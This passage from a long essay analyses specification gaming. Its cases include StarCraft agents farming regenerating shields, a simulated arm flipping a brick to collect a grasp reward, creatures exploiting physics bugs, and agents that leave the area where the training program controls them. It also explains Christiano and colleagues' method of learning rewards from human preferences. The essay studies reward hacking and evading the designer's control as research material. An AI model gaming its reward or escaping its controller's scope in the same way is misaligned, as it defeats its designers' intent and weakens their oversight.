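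Osei then trained a second robot with a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding some at the end of an episode. It also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The penalty wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because Osei had also trained this robot for longer and taken half of every batch of its training data from demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the first robot's. Even so, Osei repaired a wrong objective without fitting a reward to human judgements, though Osei had designed the loophole and so knew exactly which actions to penalise.

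### Shields that grow back

Twenty years after the theorem, researchers repeated the bicycle mistake. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan et al., 2019) introduced a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's own AI controls the enemy. The agents have to work together, for instance by concentrating their fire on a unit without using more shots than they need to kill it.

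As in NetHack, a reward for winning alone would be sparse, so the designers rewarded damage as well. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula. In words, it is

reward = damage to enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that attackers must wear down before they can damage the units' health. The shields grow back once a unit has gone for a while without taking damage. The reward counted damage to both shields and health, and subtracted nothing when the shields recovered.

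Mikayel Samvelyan described the result in a first-hand account for the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues. When the agents could have killed a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shields recover and attacked it again. Samvelyan doesn't say how much reward they gained or how many battles they lost by doing this, so his account establishes that the behaviour occurred but gives little indication of how bad it was. The loophole in the arithmetic certainly exists, though. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark, the total reward for a battle may exceed 20, the nominal maximum after scaling, because health and shields regenerate.

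A prize of 200 for winning looks large enough to prevent this, but farming the shields does not mean giving up the prize. The agents can farm first and win later. Suppose one enemy is left, with no shields and almost no health. Killing it now brings 210 points. Suppose also that its shields are worth 50 points, that it takes 20 steps for them to grow back and for the agents to shoot them off again, and that γ is 0.99. Waiting for one such cycle reduces the value of the victory by 210 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 38 points. The second helping of damage is worth 50 × 0.99²⁰, or about 41. So it pays to wait, and when the cycle is over the agents face the same choice again. (Only the rewards for the kill and the win in this example come from the benchmark.)

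The designers could have avoided the problem with a potential. Let Φ be the amount of health and shields the enemies are missing, plus 10 for each dead enemy, and set it to 0 when the battle ends. Agents would still get immediate credit for a good shot, which was the purpose of the damage reward, but when a shield grew back, Φ would fall and they would lose that credit. Nobody would have to anticipate shield farming, because agents would lose the credit for any kind of progress that was undone. According to Dharna and colleagues, the exploit was patched only after the agents had found it.

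The usual objection to closing loopholes one at a time does not apply to rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly for the same progress. A 1999 proof shows how to rule out every such loop in advance, without a reward model or data on human preferences. In the bicycle, soccer and StarCraft cases, people could also state what they wanted, which was to arrive, to play well and to win the battle, and the failures came from the extra rewards they added for partial progress.

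Critics of hand-written rewards can still fairly cite StarCraft as evidence about practice. The benchmark's designers were specialists, yet they released a reward with a fault whose remedy was two decades old. Even an exact remedy helps only when designers use it and the underlying objective is sound.

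## The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick

The first AI example in DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming is a simulated robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one but turned the red brick upside down instead. Popov, Heess and colleagues had mentioned the flip in one sentence of their 2017 paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, which is about an arm that did learn to stack.

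Their team, also at DeepMind, wanted to know whether a robot could learn such a task from a practical amount of experience. They modelled the simulated arm, which had six joints and three fingers, on a real one in their laboratory. In each episode the agent had 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. It received the positions of both bricks and the angle and speed of every joint, and controlled how fast each joint moved.

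The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. A sparse reward like this worked for each half of the task. Agents learned to grasp when lifting the brick counted as success, and they learned to stack when each episode began with the brick already in the gripper. With the most intensive training the team tried, the first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 episodes for grasping and 1,300 for stacking. But agents trained on the full task with the sparse reward learned nothing.

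To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an untrained arm lifts the brick in one episode out of 1,000 and stacks a lifted brick one time in 1,000. Then only one episode in a million brings any reward. The team's successful training on the full task took less than 10 million steps, or about 67,000 episodes, so an agent with these odds would probably have finished the run without ever being rewarded.

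### Paying for each stage

The team therefore wrote a shaping reward with several components. At every step, the agent got the reward for the most advanced stage it had reached:

| State of the task | Fixed reward per step | With smooth terms added |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers away from the brick | 0 | 0 to 0.125, rising as they approach |
| Fingers around the brick | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears the stacking position |
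| Bricks stacked | 1 | 1 |

The smooth terms tell the agent whether it is getting warmer. While it holds the brick, for example, its reward is

0.25 + 0.25 × [1 − tanh²(w × d)]

Here d is the distance from the brick to its place on the other brick, and w is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large numbers. The reward is therefore 0.5 when the brick is exactly in position, about 0.36 when d is 1/w, and close to 0.25 when the brick is far away.

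Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward and trained ten agents with each. When they added only the 0.25 for grasping to the reward for stacking, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the 0.125 for reaching made them grasp much sooner, but they still did not learn to stack. Agents solved the full task only when the reward also included the smooth terms.

The team also tested trained policies from 1,000 random starting positions per task. The policies succeeded in 99.2 percent of trials at grasping, 98.2 percent at stacking a brick already in the gripper, and 95.5 percent at the full task. These figures show that the arm could stack reliably, but they are per task, not per reward, so they don't show how much a particular reward component contributed.

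### Three mistakes in the reward

The flip came from the reward for grasping. The team wanted to reward the agent for picking up the brick, and chose a height they thought the brick could reach only if the arm was holding it. But a brick's height depends on which point one measures, and they explain that the program calculated this reward "with the wrong reference point on the brick". They don't name the point, but Irpan, who retold the story in 2018, identifies it as the bottom face.

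When a brick is upside down, its bottom face is on top, so the measured height rises from zero to about the thickness of the brick even though the brick is still on the table. If that passes the threshold, the agent gets the same reward for flipping the brick as for lifting it, and flipping is easier.

A programmer could measure from the centre of the brick instead, which stays at the same height when the brick is flipped. But standing a long brick on its end would still raise the centre. Measuring from the lowest corner would prevent both tricks, because that corner rises only when the whole brick leaves the table. The published formula uses the "height of brick 1 above table", so it is unclear which correction the team made.

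The same sentence mentions two other failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The agent received the same grasping reward whether or not its grip allowed stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Presumably the brick went below the height threshold as the arm lowered it into place.

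An agent that could predict the reward for stacking would have accepted that loss. Suppose it loses 0.25 per step for four steps while it lowers the brick, or 1 in total. Once the bricks are stacked, it gets 0.75 more per step than it did before lowering the brick, so it recovers the loss in two steps. But an agent that has never stacked the bricks has no experience of that higher reward, only of the loss.

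Under the published values, flipping the brick also earns less than stacking it. The rewards continue until the end of the episode, and the team reports that policies with a total above 100 reliably perform the full task. An agent that flips the brick at step 30 and leaves it there earns 0.25 for each of the remaining 120 steps, or 30 in all. Even if the flipped brick were close enough to the other one to earn nearly 0.5 a step, the total would be below 60. An agent that stacks the bricks by step 50 earns at least 100.

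So the flip gamed the reward for grasping, but it was a poor way to maximise the reward for the full task. Unlike the racing boat, the arm would have received more reward by doing the intended task, so its case is partly like that of the HalfCheetah robot that got stuck on its back. The full-task reward was not potential-based, so there was no general guarantee that it would leave the best policy unchanged. But a finished stack gave more reward per step than any earlier stage, and continued to do so, so the agent would not gain by delaying the finish to collect more of the smaller rewards.

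### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also reduced their reliance on shaping by changing where episodes began. In their first version, some episodes started as usual with both bricks on the table, and others started with one brick already in the gripper. The agents still learned nothing from the sparse reward, but all three shaped rewards worked better than before. Some agents could now learn the full task with extra reward only for grasping.

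In the second version, a controller the team had already trained performed part of the task, and the learning agent took over after a random number of steps. When it took over with the brick almost in place, even clumsy movements had a fair chance of earning the reward. The team shortened training episodes to 50 steps but still tested the agents on the full 150.

This time the plain reward of 1 for stacking was enough. All the agents learned a robust policy within a million steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. Training from the normal starting positions with the full shaped reward had taken up to ten times as long.

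The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the million steps do not include training the controller that provided the starting positions. A person could guide the arm instead, but somebody or something must already be able to do at least part of the task. Still, the demonstrations only helped the agent find a reward that a person had written. The agent did not have to copy them, and nobody had to infer a reward from them.

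That worked for the bricks because the team's test for a finished stack was good enough, and they had lacked a way for the agent to finish a stack often enough to learn from it. It would not have helped with CoastRunners, where the score itself favoured circling.

### How others told the story

Irpan does say "They got it to work" before describing the flip, so readers of the essay learn that the experiment succeeded. He then considers two remedies, more careful shaping and a sparse reward, which he says sometimes works but often makes the task too hard to learn. In this experiment, a sparse reward had both results, depending on where the episodes started, but he doesn't mention the change in starting positions.

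Irpan also prints the final reward function and guesses from the number of terms and coefficients that the team spent "a lot" of time on it. The formulas support that guess. Apart from the reward values, they contain nine constants that someone had to choose: three dimensions for the region that counts as reaching the brick, three for the region that counts as stacking it, the height threshold, and two constants for the smooth terms. He calls tuning a reward like this "a very unfulfilling fight" and says he has never felt he learnt anything from it. His complaint is about the labour, and it would be fair even if the tuning always succeeded.

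In the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entry credits Irpan and says that the agent learned to flip the block instead of lifting it. It leaves out the success. The spreadsheet has columns for a description, a video, the authors and the sources, but none for what the researchers did next. The entry correctly says that the reward depended on passing a certain height, whereas Irpan's essay and DeepMind's post both give the impression that it rose with the height of the bottom face. If it had, lifting the brick high, as intended, would have earned more than flipping it.

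Krakovna and colleagues, a different group of DeepMind researchers, wrote the 2020 post. They use the flip as their main example but don't mention that the arm learned to stack. They also say that the agent got its reward when it was "not touching the block". The published formulas contain no such condition, and it would be odd in a reward meant to encourage grasping.

More importantly, in the original reports, the flip came from a shaping reward for an intermediate stage, while the racing boat's score was its whole objective. The arm's designers had a separate reward for the final outcome, and they don't report that any agent gamed it. Krakovna and colleagues nearly reverse the two kinds of mistake, using the brick to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome and the boat to show what can go wrong with shaping.

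### How much one forgotten condition matters

Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller specification would require the top face of the red brick to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They point out that it is "easy to miss one of these criteria", which is part of their case for learning the reward from human feedback.

The test for stacking in the 2017 paper omits the first of these criteria. It checks whether a point near the centre of one brick is in the right place relative to the other brick, regardless of which way up the first brick is. An upside-down brick might pass if the test allowed enough leeway for it to sit badly on the studs. The 95.5 percent success rate presumably depends on the same test. The team reports no trouble from this omission, because the brick starts on the table the right way up and turning it over would be extra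 work for no extra reward. A missing condition does harm when it makes the reward easier to get, as it did with the grasping reward, but many missing conditions don't.

DeepMind later dealt with this gap through the design of the bricks. Its public set of simulated tasks, *dm_control* (2020), has bricks modelled on Duplo that snap together when the arm aligns them and presses. An agent earns the maximum reward in a stacking task only by snapping the bricks together, which should be impossible if one is upside down. The tasks go as far as taking apart a stack of five bricks and rebuilding it in a given order. DeepMind's researchers evidently did not conclude from the flip that they should stop specifying such tasks by hand.

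To someone who builds robots, the flip looks like an ordinary bug. The program measured from the wrong point, anyone watching could see the result was wrong, and the researchers later got the behavior they wanted. The arm and brick were simulated, so a failure could not damage them, and trying again took only computing time.

It can also reasonably be read as a warning. The team were specialists working on a small task in a simulator, where they knew the exact position of everything. They still ran into "several unexpected failure cases", and concluded that designers must take great care because a small mistake in reward shaping can make learning fail completely. The same rate of mistakes would be much more serious on a task with hundreds of conditions, or on one where nobody could watch the result or risk a failed attempt.

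I find the first reading the better account of this experiment and the second a reasonable worry about harder ones.

The paper is evidence that experts' first attempts at a reward are often wrong, but not that experts cannot write a good one for a task like this.

The repair also involved human judgement. The researchers saw the arm flip the brick, knew at once that this was not what they meant, and corrected the reward formula. They could instead have collected many such judgements and fitted a reward model to them, but they did not try this, so the experiment does not compare the two methods.

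## Evolved creatures, circuits and simulator bugs

The robot arm flipped its brick because of a mistake in the reward formula, so a more accurate simulation of bricks would not have stopped it. Many other entries on the lists come from evolutionary search, which breeds candidates instead of training a single agent. Some of these also had a faulty formula, while others combined a reasonable formula with a flawed simulation.

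*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes the procedure. The computer tests a population of several hundred candidates on a task and keeps those with the highest fitness. It makes the next population by combining and randomly changing the coded instructions that produced the survivors. As the cycle repeats, changes that raise fitness tend to spread.

### Falling over and growing poles

Karl Sims bred creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and control systems evolved together. Lehman and colleagues report that, for movement on land, he first measured fitness as a creature's average speed along the ground over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

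To see why falling earns a good score, imagine a creature shaped like an upright tower 10 metres tall. When it falls, its centre of mass goes from 5 metres up to about 5 metres to one side, an average speed of half a metre per second over 10 seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A single random change can lengthen a block, whereas a walking creature needs several joints that move in the right order.

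Sims kept the speed measure but delayed its start. Before each test, the program now switched off friction and the creature's muscles and let the body collapse until its centre of mass stopped sinking. It then began to measure speed, so a tower's fall no longer counted towards its score. The finished system produced creatures that crawled, hopped and walked.

Sims scored swimming by the greatest distance from the starting point, so that going in circles would earn little, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that one good push would not be enough. It is unclear whether he included these conditions from the start or added them after seeing creatures exploiting a simpler measure. Either way, his measure discouraged circling four years before the simulated bicycle rode in circles.

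Peter Krčah, who used a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that did not move. If a 15 cm jumper's weight is evenly spread, its centre of gravity peaks at about 14.5 cm, so any uniform tower taller than 29 cm scores higher by standing still.

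Krčah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower scores nothing under this rule because its bottom block stays on the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the pole swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had been lowest, so the creature scored well without jumping.

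Lehman and colleagues do not say what measure Krčah used next. With hindsight, it is easy to write a better one, such as how far the centre of gravity rises after the last part of the creature has left the ground. A tower never leaves the ground, and the pole creature's centre of gravity mostly falls after the creature leaves the ground. But this measure is untested, and Krčah's second measure probably looked just as safe when Krčah wrote it.

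A learned reward would probably have prevented both failures. Anyone watching a tower topple could see that it was not walking, and Krčah discovered the poles by watching, after the scores had looked like a breakthrough. But a run of Sims's system could require up to 30,000 tests (300 creatures over 100 generations). People could judge only a small share of these, so a reward model would have to score the rest, including bodies unlike any the judges had seen. Sims instead fixed the toppling problem by starting a measurement later.

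### Errors in the simulated world

A real tower falls over just as a simulated one does, so a more accurate physics simulation would not have fixed Sims's first measure. This suggests a way to tell a faulty objective from a faulty environment. If the behaviour would still score well in a simulation that worked as its designers believed it did, the objective is at fault; otherwise, the environment is.

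Some of Sims's early swimmers moved at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies, and here the environment was at fault. A simulator moves time forward in small steps. Sims's first version used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors build up in fast ones. In the textbook example of a weight bouncing on a spring, every Euler step multiplies the energy by

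1 + (ωΔt)²

Here Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωΔt is 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the energy by about 2.7. If the weight bounces twice as fast, the same hundred steps multiply it by about 50. A creature that twitches quickly can therefore gain energy from numerical error. The finished system used a more accurate method that adjusted its step size. Sims also had to fix a bug in collision handling, because some creatures had evolved to knock two corners of their own bodies together and shoot into the air.

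Nick Cheney and colleagues later had similar trouble with soft-bodied robots. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, which made them vibrate along the ground. The team set a larger minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

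Human judgement is a poor remedy for errors of this kind. A person might object to a creature that shoots through the water with a twitch, but would hardly notice one that got a tenth of its energy from numerical errors. Evolution selects for small advantages as well as large ones, and correcting the physics removes both.

In an experiment published in 1998, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Even an expert watching the simulation might have approved of the result. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to bring the plane to a quick but gentle halt. The fitness function favoured low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, which is what anyone would want.

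Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good solution, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store. Such a number can roll over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after 999,999. The simulator then recorded a force of zero, and the landing got a perfect score for gentleness. On a real carrier, the same software would have applied an enormous force to the plane.

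A reward model trained on the simulator's output would have had the same problem. The judges would have seen a plane that stopped efficiently with a stress reading of zero, and would have had good reason to prefer it. They could have noticed the error only if they had also seen the pressure on the drums. Feldt became suspicious because success had come too easily, which is a judgement about the whole experiment rather than a comparison of two landings. The episode later led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

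### Bugs in games

In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a set of platforms. They took the game's own score as the fitness function. One evolved player found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked and the character seemed to wander aimlessly while the score kept rising. The best published score had been around 24,000, and this player got nearly a million before the time limit. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

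A second exploit earned fewer points. The player lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, and collected the points for killing the enemy. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count this as a lost life. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, says instead that the points were enough to earn an extra life. In both accounts, the player could repeat the trick until time ran out.

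A learned reward would probably have helped here, because someone comparing the blinking platforms with ordinary Q\*bert play would see that the game was broken. A simpler remedy would be to reward completed levels instead of points, so that the agent would gain nothing by staying on a level it had finished.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment had a simpler objective. Two teams of agents trained against each other in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders were rewarded for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. This reward described the game accurately, and it produced much of the behavior the researchers hoped for. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

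The agents also found several bugs in the simulator. Seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" on it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move the box along with itself. Hiders pushed ramps into the edge of the play area at the right angle to make them pass through the wall, where the seekers could not use them.

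The objective did not cause box surfing, and the obvious fix is to let agents push only when they are on the ground. A learned reward might have discouraged it, but only if the judges considered it cheating, and they could just as easily have admired it. The researchers wanted inventive uses of objects, and a judge who did not know how the simulator moved its agents would have struggled to say why a ramp was a clever tool and a surfed box was not.

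### One exploit and two repairs

The early playground had no boundary, and some hiders picked up an object to hide behind and ran away with it forever. Dharna and colleagues say that this meant the hiders always won, but OpenAI wrote, in a description copied into the 2024 list, that it happened only "in rare cases". OpenAI's researchers built walls around the playground and subtracted reward from any agent that got outside. Dharna and colleagues admit that the case could have gone under faulty objectives, but they put it under faulty environments partly because the researchers had changed the environment as well as the reward.

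An exploit in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the set of small battles in which agents farmed the enemy's shields, makes this difficulty clearer. Jakob Foerster described it in a first-hand account for Dharna and colleagues. In the first experiments without shaping rewards, the team saw rewards going up and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster called "pretty competent", took back control and fought the battle for them.

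Without the shaping rewards, the agents could no longer farm credit for damage. If the only remaining reward was for winning, it matched the aim of the game exactly, and the agents still avoided the task. The team had wanted the agents to win by their own decisions and had assumed that nobody else could make those decisions.

The team changed the rule at the boundary so the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore list the case as a fault in the environment. They note that if the team had instead subtracted reward whenever the built-in AI took control, the same behaviour would have counted as a fault in the reward.

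The change at the boundary is the better repair because it works at every level of skill and doesn't require choosing a penalty. Suppose, for example, that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the built-in AI wins 80 percent of its battles, and untrained agents win 10 percent of theirs. Leaving the area is then worth 0.8 on average and staying is worth 0.1, so a penalty for leaving has to exceed 0.7. Once the agents can win 60 percent of their battles, a penalty of just over 0.2 is enough. A programmer who tested a penalty of 0.5 on well-trained agents would think it worked, but new agents would still leave the area and might never learn to fight.

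A learned reward probably would not have prevented this. A judge would object to the units running away only if shown that part of the battle. In the rest, they fight well and win. Foerster's team recognised the problem because they knew where the boundary was and what happened beyond it.

Classifying failures by how they were fixed makes even Sims's falling towers hard to place. They are a standard example of a bad fitness function, but Sims fixed them by changing the state in which each test began. Another case from Lehman and colleagues is just as hard to place. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the physicists' model of the forces between atoms served as both the fitness function and the simulated world. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then broke another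 law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

The physicists' decision is also a real example of people closing loopholes one at a time until they give up. But judges would have needed to know which arrangements of atoms were possible, and the physicists had already built their knowledge of that into the model.

Many cases could be classified either way, so we can't tell how often people write bad objectives by counting the entries under each heading. It is more useful to ask which repair would have been simplest and most reliable. For the twitching swimmers, the aircraft and the StarCraft boundary, that repair was correcting the environment.

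### A radio instead of an oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that went wrong because of both the measure and the surroundings. A computer evolved circuits by opening and closing switches that connected ten transistors, and it tested each physical circuit rather than a simulation.

The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second). Engineers usually set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted one without capacitors. Transistors connected at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate, so when he rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation in early trials, the search could not get started. He therefore added a shaping reward, like those for the bicycle and the robot arm, for the strength of any output, even noise.

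For any signal above 60 Hz, the full measure was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and lower for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals the target of 25 kHz. The constant *k* converts frequency to voltage, with 25 kHz becoming 3 volts. A signal at or below 60 Hz scored only *a*.

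In each test, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle and then took 20 samples, one every tenth of a millisecond. The samples covered 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles of the intended wave.

Some circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were weak amplifiers of radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuit board's tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to look like the output of an oscillator.

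The reward for amplifying noise, which Bird and Layzell blame, can only be part of the explanation. The radio circuits produced between 0.01 and 0.05 volts. If the program measured signal strength in volts, this added at most 0.05 to the score, whereas a steady signal at the target frequency added 3. The reward for strength probably favoured amplifiers early on, and the high scores then came from frequency readings that looked good during a very short test.

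A longer test, or several tests at different times, would have exposed the fluctuations. The researchers could instead have switched off the other computers or shielded the circuit from radio waves. Shielding would have been safer, because the fitness function did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself, and even a long test cannot distinguish a circuit that generates a steady 25 kHz wave from one that receives it.

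Layzell had foreseen part of this problem. He set the 60 Hz limit so that he would not reward a circuit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, but he missed another outside signal, which came from machines in the same room. This is fairly good evidence that experts cannot list every loophole in advance.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency, so the same imperfect fitness function worked half the time. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target. The usual retellings omit these successes. The 2024 list says that the algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator "but instead makes a radio", and Dharna and colleagues also describe only the radio.

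Bird and Layzell were also pleased with the radio, although the experiment failed as a way of making oscillators. They were interested in how evolution produces new senses, and for that purpose the experiment succeeded. They considered their circuit only the second device to have built a sensor for itself in a comparable way.

A learned reward would not have helped if the judges had looked at the same 2 milliseconds of data. The researchers discovered the radio because they used an oscilloscope, and anyone who plans to show judges a longer oscilloscope recording can also write a formula that uses it.

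### False assumptions about the real world

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits are relevant to machines that work in the real world, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They see the bug as a symptom of "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers made a false assumption about the world in which the agent acts. They compare it to a system that directs traffic, whose designers might assume, perhaps without realising it, that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. A capable agent could find out that this assumption was wrong. Designers are likely to make more such assumptions as tasks become more complicated.

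The evolved radio supports this reply because the experiment used real hardware. Other circuits in the same series of experiments also depended on things nobody had thought about. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, which had given the current a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The comparison with traffic is weaker for cases like Feldt's aircraft. An agent that finds a security hole in a real traffic system can go on using it, because the hole is part of the system itself, whereas the overflow existed only in Feldt's simulator. His software would have failed on its first real landing, perhaps disastrously, but engineers can guard against that kind of failure in the ordinary way, by testing the software under realistic conditions before relying on it.

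Even if the reply is right, it barely supports the argument that designers should learn rewards from human judgement. A false assumption about the world does as much harm when held by a person judging behaviour as by a programmer writing a formula. In the traffic example from Krakovna and colleagues, someone who judged the system by journey times would approve of a plan that exploited a security hole, unless they already knew about it. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct such assumptions instead of exploiting them, which is a different project from learning the reward.

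## The 2017 experiments that learned a reward from human judgements

Anyone who watched the racing boat circle its lagoon, or Sims's towers fall over, could have said that this was not the intended task. But an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice to learn a task by trial and error, which is too much for a person to watch and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the watching to a few hours. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people about a small sample of the agent's behaviour, fitted a reward model to their answers, and used the model to calculate rewards for everything else.

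### From comparisons to a reward

At the start, the agent has no reward and acts at random. From time to time, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and either picks the better one, calls them equally good, or says it is impossible to tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The team chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

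The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to every step of a clip. Let R₁ be the total for the first clip and R₂ the total for the second. The model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first clip is

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where e is about 2.718. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

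Suppose the model gives the steps of the first clip rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 2, and the steps of the second clip a total of 1. (Real clips had more steps, from 15 to 60 in the robot tasks.) The formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73, that the person prefers the first clip. If the person prefers the first clip, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person prefers the second, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over the collected comparisons, so a preference for the second clip would tend to lower the rewards in the first clip and raise those in the second.

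The team also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, to allow for mistakes. This changes the estimate in the example only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71, but it keeps every estimate between 0.05 and 0.95, so a careless click on an obvious pair can't change the model very much.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 10 to both would leave the model's prediction unchanged, so comparisons can't show whether an ordinary moment is worth 1 or −1. The sign matters when an agent can end an episode early. The agent in Irpan's story walked out of a room because staying mostly brought negative rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings, but for a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent a hint about the task, and they wanted it to learn the task only from human judgement.

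Three processes run at the same time. The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much of the model's reward as it can. The program picks new pairs of clips from the agent's practice and sends them to a person, and the model keeps adjusting to the answers. The team trained several reward models at once, usually three, and averaged their outputs. It asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

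The comparisons have to continue during training because, as the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the model's predictions are guesses. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

### Robots and Atari games

The team first tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward. It hid that reward from the agent and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent did. It also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher hidden reward.

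| Task | Who compared the clips | Result beside training on the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | People, 700 comparisons per task | Nearly equal on all eight |
| Eight robot tasks | A program, 1,400 comparisons | Slightly better |
| BeamRider, Pong | A program, 3,300 comparisons | Equal or close |
| Seaquest, Q\*bert | A program | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | A program | Worse, though the agents improved a good deal |
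| Q\*bert | People, 5,500 comparisons | Never got past the first level |
| Enduro | People, 5,500 comparisons | Better |

In the robot tasks, a person's comparison was typically 50% to 100% as useful as one by the program. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. These findings are rough because the team trained only one agent per task with human judges, but averaged several runs for everything else. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures than the paper, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Q\*bert and Breakout.

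The method was cheap and needed little human feedback. People saw less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour. The team estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

Human judges did better than the original reward or the program in two cases, both times by making the task easier to learn. In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, which an agent that steers at random hardly ever does. The judges gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, which worked as a shaping reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their comparisons then worked much better than the program's. The benchmark's formula already had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less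 useful.

In both cases the written reward already favoured the intended behaviour. Enduro's score rewards overtaking, and the robot's formula rewarded walking. The judges supplied a signal the agent could learn from, which the builders of the Lego-stacking arm had also lacked. The tests were a sensible way to find out whether the technique worked at all, but they could not show whether human judgement catches what a written reward leaves out, because success in all 15 tasks meant doing well on an existing reward.

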